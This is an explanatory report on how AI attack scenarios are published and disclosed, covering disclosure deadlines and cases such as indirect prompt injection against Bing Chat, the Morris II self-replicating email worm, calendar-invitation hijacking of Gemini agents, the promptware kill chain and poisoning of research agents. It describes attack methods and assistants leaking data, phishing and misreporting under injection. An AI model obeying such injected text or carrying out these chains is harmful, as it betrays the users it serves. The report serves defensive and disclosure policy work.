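# Publishing AI attack scenarios: hypothetical targets, educational framing and responsible disclosure

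## Attack scenarios, hypothetical targets and how vulnerabilities are disclosed

An attack scenario describes how an attacker could achieve a goal against a system, even if the system doesn't exist or nobody has tried the attack. Between 2022 and 2026, security researchers published many attack scenarios for AI systems, from thought experiments about an assistant nobody had built to working exploits against products in daily use. Publishing a scenario helps the people who run a system defend it, but may also help others attack it. People in software security have argued for decades about how to publish in ways that help defenders more than attackers, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

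### Agents, prompt injection and threat models

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to do things such as read mail, run commands or browse the web, as well as producing text. It combines a language model with ordinary software that turns some of the model's output into actions. The model receives everything as text, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page the agent has just opened. Labels can mark where each part came from. The model learns in training to respect these labels, but the software does not enforce them.

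Prompt injection is text that an AI system treats as an instruction although it comes from someone with no authority to instruct it. It is "indirect" when it arrives in content the system reads, such as an email or web page, and the victim is usually the user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, who gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, researchers send jailbreaks of the company's Claude models to a user-safety address and report security vulnerabilities through another channel.

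A threat model is a description of what a designer wants to protect, from whom, and what the designer assumes the attacker knows and can do. Calling a system "secure" means very little without one. For example, encrypting a mailbox on disk protects it from a thief who steals the disk, but not from a stranger who emails the owner hoping that the owner's AI assistant will read the message and obey it. A designer who has never considered that attack has no reason to limit what the assistant may do after opening mail. The basic defensive case for writing down attack scenarios is that someone has to describe an attack before anyone can build a defense against it, though this leaves open who should get to read them.

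Whether such a weakness counts as a vulnerability in the established sense depends on its effects. The CVE programme gives publicly known vulnerabilities the standard catalogue numbers (CVEs) that security tools track. Its definition of a vulnerability, quoted in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), is a problem in software, firmware, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. An agent that forwards private mail to a stranger clearly fits that definition, but a model that treats one group of people worse than another may not. For such cases, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose the wider term "flaw", meaning any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design.

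Even a clear vulnerability in an AI product fits poorly into the established disclosure process. Most consumer models run on the vendor's servers, where users cannot see which version they are using, and once the vendor changes something, nobody outside can reproduce the problem. CVEs for hosted services are rare, as Cattell and colleagues note. Advisories, the public notices by which vendors tell users about vulnerabilities, are also rare in practice, because vendors have less reason to write them when users have nothing to install.

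### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and silence

In full disclosure, a researcher who finds a vulnerability publishes the details without waiting for a fix. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher first tells the vendor privately, then publishes after a fix or an agreed period. The time during which the vulnerability is kept from the public is called the embargo. In non-disclosure, the details are never published, either because the researcher chooses not to publish them or because the vendor's reporting programme forbids it. The security firm VulnCheck refuses to join programmes that prohibit publication, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

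Cattell and colleagues say organised disclosure has existed for about thirty years. In October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports from researchers to vendors, announced a compromise that still stands. It told Bugtraq, a mailing list on software vulnerabilities, that from 9 October it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Some readers thought this far too slow. One critic told Government Technology that the delay helped attackers, who did not need 45 days. Another observer attributed the policy to younger staff who had grown up in an era of full disclosure, while a member of CERT's technical staff said the aim was more to publish a wider range of vulnerability information.

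The argument against keeping vulnerabilities secret is that they come out anyway. CERT/CC notes in the questions and answers attached to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that people routinely disclose vulnerabilities before vendors have had a fair chance to fix them, often with working exploits. It adds that when there is no orderly route to publication, people who find bugs often feel that going public is the only way to make the vendor act.

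Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities in its own and other companies' software, adopted deadlines after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019) calls that earlier practice "coordinated" disclosure, a narrower sense of the term than usual. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Meanwhile, evidence grew that attackers were finding many of the same bugs, so keeping them secret protected users less than it appeared to. After the team imposed a deadline, it saw one vendor respond 40% faster and another double the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own observations of two unnamed vendors, and other things may have changed in the same years, but they suggest that vendors could have moved faster under the old arrangement.

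This history explains why people disagree about what to call the practice. Coordinated disclosure used to be called "responsible disclosure", which implies that a researcher who publishes after half a year without an answer is irresponsible, but passes no judgement on the vendor who left users exposed for that time. "Coordinated" describes the procedure without assigning blame. The older term is still in use. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, described Project Zero as pushing the limits of "responsible disclosure". Anthropic uses "responsible" in the heading of its rules for reports that outsiders send in, and "coordinated" in the heading of its rules for bugs that Claude finds in other people's software.

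### Standard deadlines in late 2026

CERT/CC's policy is still to publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report. It may publish sooner when attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, and later when a fix requires changes to a standard or to core components of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation. Its *An Overview of the Coordination Process* instead counts the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor. The difference is small unless the vendor is hard to find.

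Google's Project Zero announced a change to its disclosure rule on 13 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Under the "90+30" rule it had followed since 2021, a vendor had 90 days to release a fix, and if it did, the team kept the details private for another 30 days while users installed it. The team now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a bug, whether or not a fix exists, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The period drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

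The first step gives some vendors more time before publication and others less. In the worked examples in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a fix on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a fix on day 83 led to publication on day 113. Both would now lead to publication on day 90, giving the faster vendor 13 more days and the slower one 23 fewer. A 30-day embargo shortens the time for every vendor, and ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the shorter embargoes have divided the security community.

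Anthropic announced a similar cut three days after Project Zero. For reports made from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity bugs and 45 days for the rest.

| Organisation | Deadline in November 2026 | If attackers already exploit the bug | Announced change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Likely to be shorter | None |
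| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days, under a separate Google policy | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 7 days | 30 or 45 days, by severity, from 1 January 2027 |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

Nobody else has to follow these numbers. A university group or a lone researcher may adopt one of them, negotiate a date or set none, and vendors have their own policies for the reports they receive. Google promises to respond promptly and asks for reasonable advance notice of publication in return. Google's *Expanding Transparency* sets out a change to its policy. Google will publish, at least 30 days after the fix, reports that it receives after 1 December 2026 and that earn a reward of $10,000 or more.

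Disclosure deadlines have seldom led to a bug being published before it was fixed. Google Project Zero reports that by late July 2025 it had set a 90-day deadline on 2,131 vulnerabilities that were by then fixed or still open, and had published 95 of them without a patch available to users. These were bugs in conventional software, where a fix is normally possible. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes a class of "model design failures" that all models of a similar type share and that current technology may be unable to solve, so vendors treat reports of them as low priority or out of scope. Prompt injection has no known complete patch and appears to belong to this class, so an embargo that lasts until it is fixed could continue indefinitely.

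Existing policies cover vendors that will not act. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not issue a patch, the team stops treating the report as a vulnerability and publishes the technical details with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. VulnCheck reserves the right to drop its timeline in the same situation. CERT/CC notes that when a vendor does not answer, some researchers warn the vendor and then publish an advisory themselves, and that researchers can also ask CERT/CC for help reaching the vendor.

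### Four kinds of target

To make the cases easier to compare, this report uses two orderings of its own, by target and by level of detail. No standard or disclosure policy uses them.

The most hypothetical target is an invented system that exists only in the description, so nobody can run the attack and there is no vendor to notify. A simulated system does run, but its mailbox, bank or calendar is a stand-in written by the researchers. Such a target can be less hypothetical than it looks, because the language model inside the simulation is often a commercial one, and a sentence that works on it there may also work in a product.

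The next kind of target is a copy of a real system: the researcher's own installation of software that other people also use, or a faithful rebuild of it. Testing a copy puts no users at risk, but any flaws it reveals may exist in every other installation, so the vendor has as much reason to want notice as if the researcher had attacked the original. The last kind is a live product with real users. Testing it can do damage, and the researcher may need a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, ban or report researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Cattell and Ghosh describe a long legal and policy struggle in the United States to secure such protection from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

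Hypothetical framing presents an attack as targeting an invented, simulated or purpose-built system, or as the work of an imagined attacker. Educational framing is a statement that the author publishes attack material only for teaching, awareness or defence. Readers can't judge from either framing how much usable detail the publication contains.

### Five levels of detail

Google Project Zero responded to a complaint about its announcements by saying that disclosure at any level of detail can have consequences, but that the level matters. The least detailed disclosure is the news that a bug exists. In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero started publishing the name of the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of each report. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for the team, called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The five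 levels begin just above such an alert, with the first information about the kind of weakness.

A fictional company sells a travel assistant that reads a customer's email to find bookings, builds an itinerary and can send messages for the customer.

A researcher might disclose only a class of weakness, for example by writing that assistants which read email may obey instructions in it. This gives the company's engineers a reason to check what untrusted text their product reads and what it can do afterwards, while an attacker who follows the field learns nothing new. Publications like this are best judged by marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what attackers could already do without them. That risk is close to zero for a well-known class but could be higher for one that nobody had noticed.

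A stranger sends the customer a message that looks like a notice from a hotel. While assembling the itinerary, the assistant opens the message, mistakes part of it for an instruction and sends the customer's passport scan to the stranger. This scenario gives engineers enough detail to draw up a threat model. The attack needs a way to get a message to the assistant, access to a private document and a way to send that document out. Engineers can block the last step by requiring the customer's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address. The scenario also gives an attacker a goal and a plan, but the attacker still has to find out whether any real product has these capabilities and what wording would make it obey.

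At the method level, the researcher explains how the attack got past the assistant's defences, including which kind of disguise worked, at which stage of the task, and why the company's filter missed it. Engineers at the company, and at rivals with similar products, can then check whether a proposed fix addresses the cause. The explanation also saves an attacker much of the search. Cattell and colleagues draw a parallel with spam filtering, where a report that the filter missed one email is of little use, but a report that describes an easy way around the filter is valuable. A spammer could use that second report too. For weaknesses in AI models, then, defenders and attackers may start to benefit at the same level of detail, which makes this level the hardest to judge.

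The **payload** is the exact text or code that makes an attack work, here the words of the false hotel notice. A private copy is enough for the company to reproduce the failure, confirm the repair and repeat the test after later changes. Publishing the payload also lets outsiders check the company's claims and lets operators of similar assistants test their own systems, but an attacker then need only copy the text and send it for as long as the weakness remains.

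Security researchers often publish at this level by releasing a proof of concept, a working demonstration meant to show that an attack is possible, not to cause harm. Google Project Zero defends the practice by arguing that its demonstration code almost never works as an attack without substantial further work, since it usually covers only one step in a longer attack. This defence depends on attackers still having engineering to do. A prompt injection in plain English may leave them very little, so the argument applies to AI agents only to the extent that some comparable obstacle remains.

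An **automated tool** writes many versions of the notice, sends them to the assistant, records which ones worked and builds on those. Defenders can use it to measure how often the attack succeeds, whereas a single payload shows only that it succeeded once. They can also rerun it after every model update. But an attacker who understands none of the earlier levels can run the same tool against many assistants, and blocking one wording no longer stops the attack.

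A publication can give a lot or a little detail about an attack, whether the target is hypothetical or real. A paper on an invented assistant could include a payload that works on real ones, while an advisory about a live product may name only the class of weakness.

### The facts recorded for each case

The same facts matter in every case. The first two are the kind of target and the highest level of detail that the researchers made public. The next is whether they told the vendor, and how long before publication. Whether a fix existed on the day of publication is a separate fact, because a reported vulnerability may go unfixed for months. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 5,087 vulnerabilities that the company had reported to open-source projects, and the company knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. With a hosted AI product, outsiders often have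 only the vendor's word that a fix exists. The last fact is what followed, which may be an advisory and a CVE, a payment to the researcher, an attack that reused the published material, or no visible response.

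## From purpose-built assistants to Google's Gemini

Describing a realistic attack on an invented system may give defenders time, because companies that later build such a system can learn about the weakness before release, while attackers have nothing to attack yet. One line of research can help test this argument because, between 2023 and 2025, it went from attacking a mock assistant to attacking Google's Gemini.

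### Indirect prompt injection in 2023

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. In the early examples, the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named indirect prompt injection and described what an attacker could do with it.

To try it, they built a chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it tools to search the web, fetch pages, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. All the tools returned content the researchers had prepared, and the application could not reach any real system. They built it before Microsoft launched Bing Chat and before ChatGPT had plugins, as a guess at what companies might sell. By the time they wrote the paper, real products worked much the same way.

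The most ambitious attacks ran only on this mock application. In one, the assistant opened an email, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the attacker's text to them, where other assistants might read it. In another, it contacted a stand-in for the attacker's server before each answer and picked up new instructions. In a third, the assistant saved part of the injected text in its notes. After a reset, the user asked it to read back the last conversation, and it came under the attacker's control again.

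The main live target was Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser. The researchers hid their text in pages on their own computers so nobody else could find it. They got Bing Chat to press the user for a real name, promise a fake gift card, recommend malicious links, misreport search results and deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Other injected text made it slow or useless. They also tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, but that attack depended heavily on context and lost much of its effect in larger programs.

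Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often each attack succeeded, but they reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes.

They told OpenAI and Microsoft about the weakness and published every attack prompt, along with the mock application's code. For Bing Chat, this meant releasing payloads for a live product when no complete fix was expected soon. They argued that a clear-cut defence would be hard to find and that companies were releasing products so fast that users and researchers needed to know at once. Publishing the prompts probably added little risk, since anyone who understood the idea could write them. The idea was the valuable part, and nobody could warn developers about it without also telling attackers.

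### Morris II

A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) developed the self-forwarding email of 2023 into an experiment with measured results. They named their worm Morris II after one that spread across the early internet in 1988.

The email assistants they built used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before drafting a reply, the assistant searches the user's stored mail for relevant messages and gives them to the model. The attacker sends the user an email containing a self-replicating prompt, and the assistant stores it. Later, the assistant retrieves that email while drafting a reply to someone else. The model follows the prompt and copies it into the reply, along with private details from the user's mail. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle repeats. *Compositional Threat Analysis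 of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the prompt down into a jailbreak, an instruction to reproduce the text, and a harmful task.

Another version of the worm used images. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024) quotes Nassi's explanation that a prompt inside an image could make the assistant forward the whole message to other people. Schneier called the worm "a natural extension of prompt injection", but still thought it was neat to see one working.

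The first version of the study, in March 2024, tested the worm on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, a model that accepts images. An updated version used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant that sent ten replies would infect two others on average, but only if every recipient used the same kind of assistant.

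This condition shows how artificial the setting was. The study's title uses the term "zero-click" for its worms, but *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that this means only that the victim has nothing to click. The attack still depends on an application that stores the hostile message, retrieves it and acts on it without asking anyone. The researchers controlled all the assistants, so the experiment shows that such a worm is feasible, but not that one would spread through public email. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* also reported that the demonstration took place in a laboratory.

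The Enron mail was real and people were already using some of the models, but the software that connected them was invented. A developer planning similar software could learn from the experiment immediately, while an attacker first had to find a product with the same design.

The researchers told Google and OpenAI about the worm, although they did not think either company was responsible. They thought it exploited bad design in the applications around the models, not a vulnerability in the models themselves. DesignTAXI's *Researchers Create AI-Powered Worm That Self-Spreads Across Tools Like ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI commented on the findings to Wired. Coordinated disclosure works poorly for an invented target like this one, because the people who most needed the warning were future developers of email assistants, and publishing was the only practical way to reach them. *Researchers Create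 Self Replicating Worm for GenAI Systems* quotes the researchers' aim, which was to present a threat for designers to take into account without discouraging the use of generative AI.

Later researchers had someone to report their findings to. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a paper on worms that spread between agent platforms, thanks maintainers for their feedback during coordinated disclosure.

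The Morris II researchers also published their code. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the attack still worked when reproduced with Falcon3, a model released in December 2024. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) presented the work at the security conference CCS as *Here Comes the AI Worm*, changing the subtitle from "Unleashing Zero-click Worms" to one about preventing the spread of self-replicating prompts.

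### Calendar invitations to Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) write in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that industry often underestimated the risk of such attacks, partly because many academic attacks had failed to transfer to real systems and few had occurred outside the laboratory. Two of them had worked on Morris II. For this paper, the three researchers attacked Gemini's web and mobile applications and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts.

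The attacker sent the user a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document with instructions in its title. The user then asked Gemini about the week's events, and Gemini's calendar agent fetched the titles. As precautions, Google had allowed only a central model, the orchestrator, to start other agents, and had kept each agent's working context private. But the calendar agent still had to pass its output, including the hostile title, to the orchestrator. Following the title's instructions, the orchestrator waited for the user's next ordinary remark and then called a different agent, such as the one that controlled the user's home.

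Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios and rate the risk of each to the user:

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows at home, stealing emails, a worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive speech, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file |
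| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) rank as high or above, though the paper gives the share as 73%. The abstract says that the researchers demonstrated all 14, but in the body of the paper they rely on someone else's earlier demonstration for disinformation, and for the worm they explain how an attacker could build one from the email theft they had shown.

They adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The impact of a scenario is the highest of four scores, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Most scenarios need only a laptop (3), a graduate's computing skills (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine question from the victim (2). The average is 2.5, just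 above the 2.4 required for "very likely".

This method measures how easily someone could attempt an attack, but provides little information about how often the attempt would succeed. For example, users can set Google Calendar to hide invitations from unknown senders, which would stop many strangers. Nassi and colleagues respond that most people probably keep the default setting, and that victims already know some attackers, such as a spouse or a former friend. The attacks that launch other applications, including the video stream attack, work only on Android.

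The researchers reported their findings through Google's bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025 and agreed to Google's request for 90 days to develop and deploy mitigations. They met Google by video on 6 March, and on 26 June Google asked them to include a statement in the paper. They published in August, more than two months after the 90 days ended. The paper includes the exact text of the invitations, which is disclosure at the payload level, but Google says it had protected all users by the time the paper was published.

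Google's statement lists three main changes. Gemini now asks users to confirm more kinds of sensitive action, including those that control devices or involve several applications. It also handles suspicious links more strictly, and classifiers look for malicious instructions in the content it reads. Google says it tested these defences by rerunning the researchers' prompts with many variations, but the paper includes no outside confirmation of the results.

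In the same statement, Google calls the attacks "theoretical". The word is odd because the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's own products, and because Google also thanks them for helping it "shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Researchers usually use hypothetical framing to show that nobody was at risk, but here the vendor used it to describe an attack on a product in daily use.

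Nassi and colleagues also estimate how far the risk would fall with defences of their own design, such as isolating agents from each other and checking for unusual output. They conclude that no scenario would then exceed "medium", but the margin is small. With these defences, their six likelihood scores average 1.17, just below the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely". One extra point on any of the six would raise the average to 1.33 and return the video stream scenario to "high".

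### The promptware kill chain

By January 2026 there were enough such attacks to compare. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name for them, because injecting the text is often only the first step. They call the whole class "promptware", meaning prompts that behave like malware. Schneier and Nassi are two of the paper's four authors.

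A kill chain is a list of the stages of an attack, which helps defenders look for places to interrupt it. This one has seven:

1. In initial access, the attacker's text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation is the jailbreak, if the attack needs one.
3. During reconnaissance, the prompt has the model find out which tools and data are within reach.
4. Persistence means that the instructions survive into later sessions, in stored mail or in the assistant's memory.
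5. Command and control lets the attacker send new instructions to an assistant that is already compromised.
6. In lateral movement, the attack spreads to other agents, applications or people.
7. Actions on objective are the harm itself, such as theft or opening a window.

An attack can skip stages, and no attack in the paper uses all seven. Morris II and the Gemini attacks reach five each.

A defender who fails to stop an attack at the first stage can still stop it later. For example, an assistant that cannot reliably recognise a hostile email can ask the user before writing to its memory. A filter can also compare what enters an assistant with what leaves it and block close copies. Brodt and colleagues credit this defence to the Morris II research. The filter acts only after the first infection, and its maintainers must update it as attackers find new ways to disguise the copies.

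Brodt and colleagues apply the chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the 3 from 2023 reaches four stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. The researchers conclude that attacks have grown from simple tricks into multistage campaigns.

The early part of this trend depends on which attacks Brodt and colleagues counted. They report that no incident in 2023 showed persistence, command and control or lateral movement. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated all three that year, but on a mock application, and the list includes only their attacks on Bing Chat and separate attacks on plugins, which they had been unable to test. Yet the list also includes Morris II, with five stages, although its assistants were built for the experiment too. Some of the apparent growth in attackers' skill therefore reflects products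 acquiring the memory and tools that the mock application already had.

### Did the early scenarios give defenders time?

The same list makes it possible to see when the scenarios of 2023 reached real products.

| Scenario in 2023 | Evidence in 2023 | First product in Brodt and colleagues' list | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes an assistant leak private data | Described only | Microsoft 365 Copilot, August 2024 | 18 months |
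| Instructions persist in an assistant's memory | Mock application | ChatGPT, September 2024 | 19 months |
| An assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | Mock application | ChatGPT, October 2024 | 20 months |
| An attack copies itself to other users' assistants | Mock application | AI coding assistants, December 2025 | 34 months |

These predictions hold up well, but they were fairly safe, since Greshake and colleagues had started from known categories of cyberattack and asked how each might work through a language model. The mock application could show what an attacker might achieve, but not how to get around the separation between Gemini's agents, because that depended on how Google had built the product. Most of the later cases were demonstrations by researchers, so the list is better evidence that the weaknesses existed than that criminals were using them.

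The delays gave vendors between a year and a half and nearly three years. Microsoft is the clearest case of a company that was warned directly. Greshake and colleagues told it about indirect prompt injection in general, and their paper named Microsoft 365 Copilot as a product they would have tested if they'd had access. Researchers then extracted data from that product with a malicious email in August 2024, and again by a different method in June 2025. Microsoft could have worked hard on the problem in between and still left a way in, because no complete fix was available.

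Google had separated the agents before anyone demonstrated the attack on Gemini, and it said in a statement that it sped up mitigations "already in progress". But Nassi and colleagues report that the defences Google later described were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests. User confirmation is the most telling example, because asking before an assistant opens a window does not require solving prompt injection, and a designer could have drawn that lesson from the 2023 paper. Google extended confirmations widely only after the researchers sent it videos of Gemini being hijacked.

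The early papers gave defenders time, but vendors used only part of it, and it took a live demonstration to change Google's priorities. Researchers have good reason to publish a scenario on an invented system if they want to influence the design of future products, but to get a company to repair an existing product, they will probably have to show the attack working on it.

Some developers now routinely test for indirect prompt injection. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan took 85 records of agents doing coding and personal tasks, inserted hostile text at points an outsider could reach, and checked whether the model carried out the attacker's goal. Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Anthropic's Claude models, and the report warns against comparing results between models.

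## How papers on simulated agents justify publication

Researchers who attack a simulated agent often have no vendor with whom to agree a publication date, so they decide for themselves how much to publish and whom to warn. They usually explain these decisions in an ethics statement, a short section near the end of the paper. Six papers from December 2025 to October 2026 indicate the working norm, but they are too few to show how common each practice is. Some of the six went beyond simulation but use much the same arguments.

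### Six ethics statements

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, attacked deep research agents, which search the web over several rounds and then write a long report. Such an agent decides what to look up next based on what it has already read, so a few false documents found early can steer the rest of its research. The researchers ran their own copies of three open-source agents in what they call a "strictly offline" environment. The main test agent still fetched real pages through a search service and ran on OpenAI's models, so "strictly offline" here means that the false documents never reached the public web. The researchers withheld the false documents and the scripts for making and planting them, but printed simplified versions of the prompts that generated the documents. They do not say whether they told the agents' maintainers about the attack.

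In *ObliInjection*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) studied models that combine text from many sources, such as a summary of 100 customer reviews. By tampering with a single review, they could often make the model write the summary they wanted. They notified seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and were still waiting for replies when they wrote the paper. Anyone who wants the code and data has to ask permission and explain the intended use. The abstract says both are available on GitHub, which is consistent with the permission requirement only if access to the repository is restricted too.

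Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied injected instructions that stay inactive until a later event in the conversation triggers them. They tested seven models in a benchmark's banking, travel and office applications, then nine products, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Assistant. In the product tests, they used only their own accounts and planted only invented data. They are withholding the dataset, the program that generated it and all product-specific details until every affected vendor has had notice and a standard period to respond. After that, they plan to give the generator to vetted researchers who ask for it.

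*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes an attack on real interviews. On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, 125 of them with scientists. Li found 24 in which a scientist seemed to discuss published work, and used AI agents with web search to match six of them to specific publications. Some of these publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Li told Anthropic the day after the release, and did not publish the names, prompts or code.

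The other two papers are about jailbreaks. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and notified none of the companies "because no novel technical vulnerability was identified". The testing software is public, but researchers have to request the successful prompts. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) present an automated tool for finding jailbreaks and acknowledge that they did not notify vendors before submitting the paper. They published the tool and its starting prompts but withheld the full collection of attacks it found. Vendors can request the attacks on their own models.

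| Paper | Target | Withheld from the public | Notice to vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Own copies of three open-source agents | False documents, scripts for making and planting them | None mentioned |
| Wang and colleagues | Open and commercial models, with test data | Code and data, except on request | Seven companies notified, replies awaited |
| Szczepaniak and colleagues | Seven models in a benchmark, nine live products | Dataset, generator, product-specific details | Under way but incomplete |
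| Li | Public interviews with real people | Names, prompts, code | One day after the interviews came out |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Commercial models | Exact prompts, two of the test goals | None |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Publicly available models, some commercial | Full collection of successful attacks | None before submission |

### Marginal risk as an inequality

Three of the statements refer explicitly to the marginal risk of publishing or the marginal gain to attackers, and the others imply something similar. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) argued that whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on how much effort defenders can put into finding a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard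 it is to spread to everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their conclusions about disclosure from software security. Disclosure often favours defenders in that field, but they argued that nobody should assume the same of AI research.

A simple inequality captures much of this. Let N be the number of attackers who would have the method without the publication, E the number who gain it from the publication, and d the share of attacks that defenders stop because they read it. If each attacker tries once and does the same damage, publication reduces harm when:

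(1 − d) × (N + E) < N

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 800 attackers would find a method without publication, and that all 800 attacks would succeed. Publishing everything gives the method to 200 more attackers. If it also leads defenders to stop 10% of attacks, 900 of the 1,000 succeed, so publishing everything does more harm than good. Now suppose that the researchers describe the method but withhold their tools, and only 50 of the 200 newcomers make it work. If defenders still stop 10% of attacks, 765 of the 850 succeed, which is fewer than the 800 that would succeed without publication.

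In this example, full publication is therefore justified only if defenders stop more than 20% of attacks, while the restricted version requires them to stop only about 6%. The comparison assumes that defenders do just as well without the tools, which may be false. Originality also matters, because if nobody would otherwise have found the method, N is zero and publishing it can't reduce the number of successful attacks.

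### Weaknesses that are already known

Saying that a weakness is already known amounts to saying that N is large and E is small. Owiredu-Ashley points out that earlier papers had documented the general kinds of prompt that worked. Alotaibi and Ahmed took their harmful test requests from public benchmarks that vendors already use, and their tool's strategies from published research. Li argues that the attack needs only widely available AI services and no advanced skill, so motivated attackers could find it themselves and may already have done so.

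This is a reasonable argument for publishing a general description, but a poor one for not telling the vendor. A company may know every harmful request in a benchmark without knowing which inputs got its model to comply. Owiredu-Ashley withholds the exact prompts because they could give attackers "operational uplift", but the same prompts would help the company fix its model. Sending them would have taken little effort, and Anthropic has an address for such reports. Another reason Alotaibi and Ahmed give is that they are not releasing the full collection of attacks. That protects users, but it has no bearing on whether to tell vendors privately. They intend to notify vendors before submitting future work if they find attack structures that nobody has reported.

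This argument is also in some tension with a paper's need to contribute something new. Szczepaniak and colleagues introduce "a new type of prompts", but their ethics statement describes "an attack class already demonstrated in the wild". Both can be true, because other researchers had shown individual delayed attacks, including one on Gemini, and the paper adds a controlled comparison and tests on many products. The added risk of publishing then comes from these additions, since an attacker who knew of one delayed attack on one assistant now learns that the approach works on nine products from several vendors.

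Li's argument has a different difficulty. Each attempt to identify an interviewee cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes, so the main thing an attacker lacks may be the knowledge that the attack works, which the paper supplies. Li withholds the detailed prompts partly because the attack is so easy. This makes sense if the worry is more about a curious colleague than a determined attacker. Such a colleague might use a ready-made prompt but would not spend an afternoon developing one, so publishing the prompts would have substantially increased the risk from people like this.

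### What defenders gain from the description

Pan and colleagues justify disclosure by saying that work on countermeasures "requires a threat model". Their experiments are good evidence for this. They scored each report by the share of its claims that matched the false documents, giving more weight to claims that shape how a reader understands the whole topic. They then asked whether the damage came from the amount of false evidence or from its effect on the agent's research plan.

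To separate the two, they took plans from earlier runs and varied the number of false documents available to each search. With a plan from a lightly poisoned run, the score stayed at 14.1% when the number of false documents rose from one to five. With a plan from a heavily poisoned run, the score was 22.8% even with one false document per search. The plan caused much of the damage, so a developer who only filters the documents may leave the main problem unsolved.

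This led the researchers to a defence that reminds the agent of the user's original question whenever it plans more research. On ten test questions, the defence cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3%. A developer who knew only that research agents can believe false documents would have had little reason to choose this fix. The description of the method was useful to defenders even without the false documents themselves.

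In other cases, defenders need the withheld material. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that existing detectors were poor at recognising dormant instructions, mainly because nobody had trained them on examples. Retraining such detectors on output from the new generator cut the attack's success rate from 34.3% to about 8%, and the researchers' own detector cut it to 3.0%. But the researchers are withholding the generator, among other things, so a small company can learn from the paper that it needs this training data but cannot download it. Withholding the generator lowers both E and d in the inequality, and nobody has measured which falls further.

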